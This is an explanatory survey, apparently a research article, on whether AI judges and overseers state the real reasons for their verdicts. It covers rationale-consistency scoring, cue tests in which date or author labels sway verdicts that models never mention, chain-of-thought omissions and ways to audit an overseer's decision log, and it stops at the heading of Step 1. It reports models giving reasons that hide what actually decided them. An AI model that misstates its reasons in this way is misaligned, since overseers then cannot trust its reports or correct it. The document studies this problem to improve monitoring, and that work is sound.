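The wording of the request may affect how readily a model defends a recorded verdict. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it and knew it was theirs. The tendency disappeared when the researchers told them another model had given the answer. Asking an overseer to assess "the recorded verdict" might so produce a more critical response than asking it to explain "your verdict". But the evidence is mixed, as Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote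 a patch hardly changed its rating.

A developer could test whether an overseer's explanations support its verdicts by asking it to explain the same action in two separate calls, one showing the verdict it actually gave and the other showing the opposite verdict. If the overseer defends both equally well, its explanations are no evidence for either verdict. If it objects to the opposite verdict, it has at least judged the action again.

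Current overseers may do better on such a test than the models described here. Wu's list includes Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini but no GPT-5 or later model, and the newest judges in *PRIMEAPE* are from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither study tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Newer models may be better at noticing that a recorded verdict doesn't suit the action, but in a new call their only record of the original decision will still be what the prompt contains.

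## Does a correct verdict come with the right reason?

A stated reason can support a correct verdict and still miss what decides the case. The overseer that blocked the upload of customer addresses because the file was large made this mistake. Researchers have tested for it by comparing judges' reasons with experts' comments and with errors the researchers had planted.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two replies to a user whose presentation went terribly. Reply A sympathizes and offers advice in a bulleted list. Reply B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A is better because it is kinder. A judge that prefers A because bullet points are easy to scan reaches the correct verdict, but it might also prefer an unkind reply with bullet points.

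### Why accuracy can't settle it

When a judge chooses between two answers, a guess is right half the time. Suppose that a judge finds the decisive flaw in a share k of the cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 80% then means that k is 60%, so a quarter of the correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If the judge uses a shortcut, even more of its correct verdicts can lack the right reason. For example, if the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer also scores 80% without finding any flaws.

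Lai and colleagues found that two AI judges with similar accuracy differed in how often they gave the right reason for a correct verdict. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired chatbot answers with experts' preferences and comments. Qwen3-14B chose the answer the experts preferred 74.1% of the time, and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge, did so 74.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' reasons with reference explanations it had compiled from the experts' comments. When the verdict was correct, the reason missed the decisive factor 40% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B.

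The researchers then used each judge to train the same small model, rewarding it for answers that the judge rated highly. The rewards rose steadily in both cases. On separate tests, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Comparing only two judges isn't enough to establish that poor reasons caused the collapse, but nothing in the accuracy figures suggested it would happen.

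### Counting the experts' points

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a finer measure, which they call Rationale Consistency. It is the average share of the experts' points that a judge also makes. They calculate it in four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments on a pair of answers into separate points and drops vague ones, such as a bare statement that one answer is better.
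2. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.
3. Another model compares the two lists. It scores each expert point from 0, if the judge missed it, contradicted it or made it only vaguely, to 1, if the judge made it fully.
4. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one expert point, so a single broad reason can't earn credit several times.

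Let Rₖ be the number of expert points for pair k, and Sₖ the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows. Over N pairs,

Rationale Consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Rₖ)

The main test has 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, split equally among code, science and technology, general conversation, and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven expert points, with an average of 4.37.

In one pair, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a "count limit 100" and the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, both preferred answer B, as the experts did, but their reasons were very different.

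| Expert point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A leaves out the name Tips | 0 | 1 |
| Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | 0 | 0 |
| Answer A exceeds 100 characters | 0 | 1 |
| Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | 0 | 1 |
| Share recovered | 0/4 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Answer B had a heading saying that its advertisements were under 100 characters. The o3-mini model praised the heading, along with B's emoji and clear labels, but did not check the length of either answer. The o3 model noted that at least two of A's advertisements were 110 to 120 characters long.

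Wang and colleagues tested 19 models: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o3-mini), four Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 3 Pro, four Claude models from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5, three DeepSeek models and three Qwen3 models. Most chose the experts' preferred answer roughly 76% to 82% of the time. Rationale Consistency varied much more, from about 0.2 to just under 0.4, with GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro among the highest scorers. Although o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. These results date from February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

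Wang and colleagues call a correct label reached on wrong grounds "deceptive alignment". The term usually describes a model that behaves well in training strategically, in order to pursue a different goal later, and it has that meaning in the works they cite for it, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues and by Joe Carlsmith. Nothing in the o3-mini example suggests such a strategy, since a judge that relies on emoji and headings is only using a shortcut.

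### How to read a score of 0.4

Two checks suggest that the measure is stable. When DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model, the tested models' scores were nearly the same (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked in a similar order on a second test, which used 207 pairs of creative writing and different annotators (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

But a score of 0.4 doesn't mean 60% of a judge's reasons were wrong. The matching model has instructions to favour low scores, and a judge limited to five reasons can recover at most five points out of seven. The checklists also combine several experts' comments. The reliability checks did not measure how many of these points one expert would recover alone, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

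The measure also gives every point the same weight. In the Tips example, omitting the hashtags lowers a judge's score as much as omitting the product's name. The fourth point is a fault in the winning answer, so a judge could leave it out and still fully explain why B is better. Rationale Consistency therefore measures how complete a reason is as well as whether it names the decisive features.

Lai and colleagues asked more narrowly whether the reason for a correct verdict names the decisive factor, and their results look much better. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with extended reasoning missed that factor in 11.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37.9% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it had also written the reference explanations and done the scoring. Models that reasoned at length before answering usually did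 better, but DeepSeek-V3.2 missed the factor more often with extended reasoning (29.5%) than without it (24.9%).

A strong judge can usually name the main reason for a correct verdict while missing most of what the experts noticed. The main reason may be enough for an overseer that blocks an action, but an agent that uses the reason to revise its work also needs the other points the experts noticed.

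### Invented reasons and unlisted errors

Rationale Consistency divides by the number of expert points, and reasons that match none of them don't affect the score. If o3 had used a spare place on its list to complain about a wrong phone number from another advertisement, its score would still have been 0.75. The measure can't detect a failure of reason-item match, because the matching model receives only the two lists, without the question or the answers.

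This also lets a factually doubtful reason earn credit. In another example, a user wanted to stop futurize, a tool that converts Python code, from adding certain imports. The experts called the flag in answer A incorrect or nonexistent, and faulted answer B for not mentioning that its flag was undocumented. A judge that Wang and colleagues had trained said that A's flag existed but did something else, and that B's flag did not exist. The experts and the judge seem to disagree about which flags are real, but both of the judge's reasons counted as matches, and it scored 0.75.

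A true reason can also receive no credit because the experts did not list it. In a third example, two answers described the fighting moves of a video game character named Valencia Inferno. Answer B introduced them as her "novelists" instead of her movelist, and later called her "Valcia". An untrained judge identified both errors, but the experts had listed neither, so the judge's score of 0.33 came entirely from a third reason. Another version of the judge also identified both errors and scored 0.

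The Tips example shows that a checklist can depend on interpretation. The experts took "count limit 100" to mean characters. A's four advertisements total about 65 words, so a judge that took the limit to mean words would have found no violation and lost the point.

Also measuring precision, the share of the judge's reasons that match an expert point, wouldn't solve these problems. Precision would fall equally for the phone number and for "Valcia", so an auditor has to check each unmatched reason against the item itself to tell them apart.

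### Training a judge on its reasons

Developers usually train judges by rewarding correct verdicts. The judge writes its reasons before its verdict, but the reward doesn't depend on whether those reasons are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a misconception that rewarding correct verdicts alone will teach a model good analysis.

Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone made reasons worse. The share of one model's reasons that cited specific evidence in the answers fell from 93.6% to 45.4%, and generic statements such as "Response B is more detailed" became more common. The share that concerned only style rose from 3.8% to 26.2%. The model did less careful checking because it added little to the reward.

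Their alternative multiplies two rewards:

total reward = reason reward × verdict reward

The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reason reward is *average precision*, which depends on the order of the reasons. Each reason that matches an expert point contributes the share of reasons up to and including it that match. The reward is the sum of these shares divided by the number of expert points.

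In the Valencia Inferno example, the judge trained in this way gave five reasons, and the first, third and fifth matched the three expert points. Its reason reward would be

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76

If the three matching reasons had come first, the reward would be 1. Unlike Rationale Consistency, this reward therefore penalizes unmatched reasons, but only those that come before a matching one. It penalizes them whether or not they are true. Here, the second and fourth reasons lower the reward even though they identify real errors, "novelists" and "Valcia".

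When the rewards are multiplied, the judge earns nothing unless its verdict is correct and at least one of its reasons matches. The researchers also tried adding the rewards, with a weight of 0.8 on reasons and 0.2 on the verdict. A wrong verdict with perfect reasons would then earn 0.8, while a correct verdict with no matching reason would earn 0.2. The judge trained on this sum did slightly better on benchmarks (an average of 85.5%, compared with 84.6%), but its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the judge trained with multiplication.

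The table shows how training changed Rationale Consistency.

| Test | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The rise from 25% to 37% was measured on the same kind of data that the judge trained on. On creative writing, training on reasons prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model. Part of the gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from the judge learning what that dataset's experts tend to mention.

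However, the training also made verdicts more accurate on other tests. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist being swayed by style, compared with 84.9% after training on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, it scored 82.0% instead of 75.7%. JudgeBench consists of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, so imitating the experts' taste could not easily have produced that gain.

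Wang and colleagues then used the judges to train a chatbot. The chatbot scored 69.1% on creative writing when they used the judge trained on reasons, and 62.0% when they used the other judge. The scores on difficult general prompts were closer, at 21.2% and 19.1%, and their margins of error overlap.

The method needs detailed human comments, which are expensive. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to reduce the cost by drawing reusable criteria from a set of human critiques and applying them to data that contains only verdicts.

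### Counting a catch only for the right reason

A checklist of several points suits open-ended answers. When an item has only one flaw, the auditor can just require the overseer to name it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses this method for answers that cite outdated documents.

They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet, whose publisher records which ones replace which. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, a standard for sending email, in 2008. From each of 48 such replacements, Shah and colleagues made three answers to a question about which document specified the standard on a given date, and paired them with a fourth:

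- a *fault*, which cites the old document for a date after its replacement;
- a *control*, which cites the new document for the same date;
- a *date control*, which cites the old document for a date when it was still in force;
- a *decoy*, which cites a different document that a newer one has amended but not replaced.

Only the first answer is wrong. The judge could give several findings, each with a reason from a fixed list: replaced, not yet published, not applicable, content error, unsupported or other. A fault counted as caught only if the judge said the cited document had been replaced.

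Shah and colleagues scored reasons because an overseer can easily flag a fault for the wrong reason. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, without the text of either document. It flagged all 24 faults but gave the right reason for only 11. When it could see the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, it flagged 43 of 48 faults, all for the right reason.

With the same information, scoring the judges by their reasons made a large difference on correct answers. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 controls, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B each objected to 19, but none of these objections claimed that the document was out of date. If scored by verdict alone, the judges would have appeared to make the error under test on about two in five correct answers.

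An overseer can give the right reason for a verdict simply because it tends to give that reason whether or not it applies. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults for the right reason, about as many as the leading models. But it also made a false claim about whether the document was current in 43 of the 48 date controls, because it objected to almost any old document, whatever the date in the question. An auditor who read only the reasons for the 42 correct catches would have missed this. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer being accepted, reduced the false alarms to 5.

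A judge can also take the right reason from the prompt. When the prompt included a line from the publisher's record, the four judges in the main study caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A database lookup would have caught them all. To see what the judges added beyond a lookup, Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed those old documents as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught for the right reason.

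| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges could see both documents in every condition, but most of them did much worse when the record pointed to the opposite conclusion. They usually accepted the answer without any finding. Telling them that the record might omit replacements let them recover most of the catches they had lost, except for Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms on the decoys, which GPT-5.5 flagged 8 times out of 48 and Gemini 6 times, the same counts as with no record.

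The fixed list of reasons hid some of what the judges had detected. When Shah and colleagues added an option for a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, while the other judges rarely or never did. A developer who uses a fixed list should therefore include an option for conflicting evidence.

These results come from one collection, in which a new document often repeats the title and abstract of the one it replaces. Replacements may be harder to recognize among contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original.

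### Naming a planted error

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked judges' explanations against errors planted in the answers. GPT-4o wrote flawed versions of correct answers in medicine, law, mathematics and other fields, each with one planted error: a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstated claim or a missing condition. Seven judges chose the better answer in each pair and explained why in two to four sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked whether the explanation named the planted error.

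The researchers call the result *rationale quality* and calculate it only for correct verdicts. Of 700 such explanations, 100 from each judge, 622 (89%) named the planted error. A person reviewed all 78 that Claude had rejected and would have accepted 10, mostly explanations of a missing condition. The reviewer also agreed with all 42 accepted explanations in the sample. The true figure may be closer to 90%, though the reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which makes agreement more likely. An explanation that named some other real error in the flawed answer counted as a failure, so this measure too can undercount valid reasons.

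Leaving out wrong verdicts can make a weak judge look good. On 245 hard pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, GPT-4o-mini had a rationale quality of 75%, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86%. But GPT-4o-mini was right on only about 27% of these pairs, compared with 90% for Claude. Multiplying accuracy by rationale quality gives the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and the right reason:

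GPT-4o-mini: 0.27 × 0.75 ≈ 20%

Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.897 × 0.857 ≈ 77%

The figures for rationale quality on the hard pairs are very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini runs from 25% to 100%, which is what you would get from a sample of four explanations if three were good.

Li and colleagues also had the judges compare each pair with the answers in the opposite order, to see whether position affected the verdict. They had to exclude the explanations given in these trials, because the model checking the explanations was always given the original labels. The correct answer was always labelled A in the original order and B after the swap. If a judge correctly wrote "Answer A contains an error" after the swap, the checking model would have treated this as a criticism of the correct answer.

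The exclusion limits the measure to cases in which the correct answer came first. A judge that favors the first answer gets some of these verdicts right because of position. Its explanations might look better when the correct answer comes second, where it has to overcome that bias to be correct. Researchers could keep both sets of explanations by showing the checking model the answers in the same order and with the same labels that the judge saw.

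## Did the stated reason produce the verdict?

A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can name a real error in the second. The error supports the verdict, and an expert might cite it too, but the judge would have chosen the first answer even if the second had no error. Likewise, an overseer that blocks an upload of customer addresses can give the addresses as its reason even if it would have blocked any upload.

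Such omissions are easy for a model to make because nothing in the process forces it to mention a date or an author's name that may have changed its verdict. Explanations usually discuss clarity, accuracy or completeness instead. Most pairs of answers have enough merits and faults for a model to write two sentences in favour of either one. Some models in Wu's experiment even found merits in an answer they had rejected.

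### The cue test

A reader can't tell from a reason what it leaves out. Researchers therefore change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. For a judge that compares two answers, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a pair of answers and keep their text fixed.
2. Attach a cue to each, such as "written recently (in 2025)" to the first and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" to the second, and record the judge's verdict and reason.
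3. Swap the cues and ask the judge again.
4. Repeat with many pairs, measure how much the verdicts shift, and count the reasons that mention the cue.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of how well models evaluate creative writing. The models always chose the most probable next token.

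GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and the other had the 1950 label. After the swap, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. The *verdict shift rate* (VSR) is the difference:

VSR = P(first answer | new, old) − P(first answer | old, new) = 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30

The *cue acknowledgement rate* (CAR) is the share of reasons that mention the cue. It was zero for both models on every cue. The reasons instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

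The two percentages differ by 30 points, but anywhere from 30 to 86 of the 100 verdicts could have changed, because some may have moved toward the answer labelled 1950 and cancelled out moves in the other direction. For the same reason, a VSR of zero doesn't prove that a cue had no effect.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, three proprietary (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) and three open-weight (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B). The researchers invented all the labels, which covered the date, the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

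The table gives the results for pairs of stories. A positive shift favours the story labelled as new, human-written or by an educated author.

| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: mentioned | Human or LLM: shift (points) | Human or LLM: mentioned | Education: shift (points) | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
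| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for the author's age, which no judge ever mentioned, also moved verdicts on stories by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 20 for Qwen3. Gender labels, also never mentioned, shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction.

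On the ELI5 answers, two judges mentioned the cues much more often. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and education in 58%, and Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% and 76%. The other four never mentioned the date and mentioned education in at most 7% of reasons. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that open-weight models acknowledge cues more than proprietary ones, but only Gemma and Qwen3 support this pattern. Llama is also open-weight, and its rates were close to those of the proprietary models.

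Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it affected the verdict. The ethnicity label appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons on ELI5 and 25% of Gemma's, but their verdicts shifted by only −3 and 0 points. The models may have used the label only to identify an answer, or changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

The reasons that mentioned the cue may also not be the ones given for the verdicts it changed. Gemma's verdicts on ELI5 shifted by 37 points with the date, and 46% of its reasons mentioned the date, but the two figures could describe largely different pairs. A better measure would count mentions only for pairs where swapping the labels reversed the verdict. A mention rate of zero is informative without this refinement, because it means that none of the reversed verdicts came with a mention.

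Both papers expect a faithful judge to ignore the labels, which combines two requirements: that the judge be unbiased and that it state its real reason. A judge that writes "I prefer the first answer because it is from 2025" is biased, but its reason is faithful. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but left implicit a bias concerning answers presented as refined. This may be because citations sound like a respectable reason for a preference.

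The 2026 paper is not a full replication of its predecessor, because GPT-4o's figures for the date labels are identical in both papers. All the judge models are also more than a year old.

### Labels on nearly equal summaries

A label can change the wording of a reason without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels affected the reasons, the verdicts or both. In most of their experiments, the same language model had written both summaries of a document, so neither should have won. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

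Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters saw the pairs under five conditions:

- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: the correct source labels, with summary 1 attributed to a language model and summary 2 to an older summarization program.
- *Flip*: the same labels, reversed.
- *Placebo*: a credible but uninformative badge.
- *Reveal-After*: the reversed labels first, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

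In the pairs written by a single model, even the Truth labels were partly false, because no older program had written summary 2. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 when prompted only for a verdict and a short explanation.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
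| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but their presence seems to have mattered more than their content. Reversing the labels did not move the judges toward summary 2, as it would have if they had simply favoured the summary attributed to a language model. A reason such as "I chose the summary by the language model" would therefore not have been faithful either.

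In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, which Tapwal and colleagues attribute to the labels. But Mistral had chosen summary 1 every time under the reversed labels, so its revisions moved away from the summary the corrected labels favoured. It may have changed its verdicts only because the researchers asked again.

To measure drift in the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict under Blind and Flip. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

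δ = (1 − cos) / 2

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A drift (δ) of 0 therefore means the explanations are the same, and 1 means they are as different as possible.

Tapwal and colleagues report drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. These values are hard to believe, because a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much more alike. The figures may instead be the share of explanations whose drift exceeded some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made it sound more confident, drift was a more plausible 0.08 to 0.28.

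Another measure was the share of explanations closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. When the verdict was unchanged, this share was about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama, and at most 10% for the other three judges.

Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they prompted the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Judges then recognized many ties when there were no labels, but labels undid much of the benefit. Gemma called 84% of pairs ties without labels (Blind) and only 22% with them (Truth). The prompt also made judges more likely to reward padding and then describe it favourably.

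In the second remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. The judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties under Blind and about as many under Truth, Flip and Placebo. They revised only 5% to 22% of verdicts after the labels changed.

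People also called most of these pairs ties, so the verdicts improved. But a judge that called every pair a tie would be just as stable. In a separate test, the judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to one from an older program, but the paper doesn't say which prompt they used, so it's unclear whether judges can still recognize real differences under Proof-Before-Preference.

### Editing the reason to see if the score changes

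Writing the evidence first helps only if the score depends on it. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested this dependence. The evaluator models listed the errors in a story or summary, explained each one, rated its severity from 1 to 5, and then gave the text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list, left the text unchanged, and had the model generate the score again.

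The most drastic edit added an error of maximum severity that covered the whole text, with the explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". The table shows how often the score stayed the same.

| Evaluator | Stories (HANNA) | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (QAGS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 81% | 34% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78% | 29% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56% | 50% | 76% |

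Removing errors also had a limited effect. In a typical case, deleting all but one error changed between 32% and 37% of the scores. The scores often depended less on the severity numbers than on how serious the written explanations sounded.

An unchanged score isn't always a sign of unfaithfulness. The evaluator could still see the text, so it may have recognized that the added error was not there and rightly ignored it. But this can't easily explain the scores that moved the wrong way. When Terentowicz and colleagues reduced the severity of every error by one point, about 10% of the texts with the highest score received a lower one.

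If software calculates the score from the errors a model lists, the list fully determines the score. Terentowicz and colleagues cite TIGERScore, which does this by adding up the penalties for individual errors, although its scores agree less well with human judgments. A misleading label could still influence which errors the model lists.

### How strongly a reason favours its verdict

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, by Zhao and Daumé, gives an example in which GPT-4 explained why a hotel review was truthful and then why it was deceptive. Both explanations cited the review's positive language. A reason given for both verdicts can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

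Zhao and Daumé measure this with the model's own probabilities. Let q be the question, a the verdict, ¬a the opposite verdict and e the explanation. The score compares how likely the model M is to write the explanation under each verdict:

C(e) = log [M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a)]

By Bayes' rule, this equals the change in the log-odds of the verdict once the model has read the explanation. If the model gives a two-way verdict a probability of p before reading the explanation and p′ afterwards, then

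C(e) = log [p′ / (1 − p′)] − log [p / (1 − p)]

The experiments use the second form because the probability of a two-way verdict is easier to estimate than the probability of a long text. In the invented example below, an overseer gives blocking the upload an 80% probability before reading a reason. The logarithms are natural.

| Reason for the block | Probability of a block after reading it | C(e) |
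|---|---|---|
| "This would publish customer addresses" | 98% | ln(49) − ln(4) = 2.5 |
| "The action is an upload" | 80% | ln(4) − ln(4) = 0 |
| "The user often shares files" | 60% | ln(1.5) − ln(4) = −1.0 |

Reading the last reason makes the overseer less likely to block the upload, so that reason gets a negative score even though the overseer would still block it. Reasons that score above 2 count as consistent.

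Zhao and Daumé tested three models that they had trained to recognize fake hotel and product reviews. An explanation got a negative score if the model was less sure of its verdict after reading it. This happened with 86% of the explanations from Mistral, 75% from Llama-2 and 62% from Yi-1.5. These percentages probably overstate the problem. A model that is 99.9% sure before reading an explanation and 99% sure afterwards gets a score of −2.3, although it is still almost certain of its verdict. Adding any text to a prompt might cause such a drop. The scores also depended on how the prompt was worded, and the rankings from different wordings were only moderately to strongly correlated.

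The researchers then trained the models to write explanations with higher scores. To check whether the new explanations were also more faithful, they gave a second model 10 or 20 of the first model's verdicts with explanations, then tested how well it predicted further verdicts without explanations. The second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than with the original explanations.

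A high score is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A judge might choose an answer because of its 2025 label but praise its clarity. If the praise makes the model more likely to choose that answer, the reason scores well even though it never mentions the label. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and the published version handles only two-way verdicts. An overseer that either approves or blocks an action would meet both requirements if its developer could see the probabilities.

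### Objections to cue tests

Some influences may be too small to mention. Suppose an overseer blocks an action in 40% of calls without a cue and 50% of calls with it. If the cue only ever encourages blocking, it accounts for one in five of the blocks made with the cue present, and a faithful overseer could omit it from its stated reasons for the others. Random variation also complicates the count, so Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter that makes estimates from this kind of test more robust when noise dominates.

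This objection can't account for the largest effects. Date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and it never mentioned the labels. When two answers are nearly equal, the judge may have relied mainly on their content, and the label may only have decided between them. But a user told that clarity decided the verdict would still wrongly expect the same verdict if the label changed.

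The cues are also artificial. Few real prompts claim that an answer dates from 1950, and acknowledgement rates vary too much to carry over to other settings. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3's reasons for ELI5 answers but only 5% of those for stories. A cue test therefore shows that a judge can leave out a decisive influence, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. More natural cues, such as padding in a summary or an earlier score left in the prompt, can have similar effects. A developer can test with cues that the overseer actually encounters, such as file names or the name of the agent that proposed the action.

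Some cues may be relevant. An explanation from 1950 could be out of date, so the judge could reasonably use the date, but the judge would also have more reason to mention it.

The most difficult objection is that the features named in a reason may have influenced the verdict even if the reason omits a cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) examined this in small models that wrote out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. A hint in the prompt pointed to another answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor preferred it. When the model switched to that answer, its reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

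Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. Such reasoning could be incomplete without being invented. For instance, a hint might lead a model to generate arguments for the professor's answer, and those arguments might then lead it to choose that answer.

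Zaman and Srivastava also generated the reasoning repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts barely made a mention of it more likely. The researchers conclude that many omissions happen because a short explanation has to leave so much out.

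A mention of the cue in another attempt is little help to a user who reads only one reason. The defence is also weaker for the judges in the two cue-acknowledgement studies, because they gave the verdict before the reason, so the cue could not have influenced the verdict through the text of the reason. The features cited in the reason may still have affected the model before it wrote anything. Testing that requires changing those features, such as the contents of the address file.

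Putting the reasoning first doesn't ensure that it mentions the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reasoning models acknowledged hints as rarely as 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models can also solve more problems without visible reasoning. More of what decides a verdict may therefore be missing from the written reasoning.

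## How can a log of decisions be checked?

An organisation that runs an overseer may have a log of thousands of actions, each with a verdict and a stated reason, but no list of the reasons that describe the wrong item. Reading every entry would cancel most of the saving from using an overseer. The following procedure estimates the share of mismatches from a sample:

1. Require each reason to include the item's identifier and a verbatim quote from the item, and have a program check both.
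2. Hide the item and ask an auditor to pick it out of several candidates, given only the reason.
3. Attach some reasons to the wrong items on purpose, to measure how often the auditor makes mistakes.
4. Rerun a sample of decisions in fresh contexts.

Researchers have already used programs to check quotes, repeated runs, and corrected statistically for an auditor's mistakes. The candidate test and the planted mismatches are illustrative proposals for using similar methods to check whether a stated reason matches the item judged. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

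The log has to contain the exact text the overseer received, including the history, its full answer, and the model version. Without the input, nobody can repeat a decision or tell what else was in the context. If an overseer returns only a fixed text, as Claude Code's classifier does in most sessions, there is no stated reason to compare with the action, so a reviewer can only rerun the decision.

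### Step 1: identifiers and quotes

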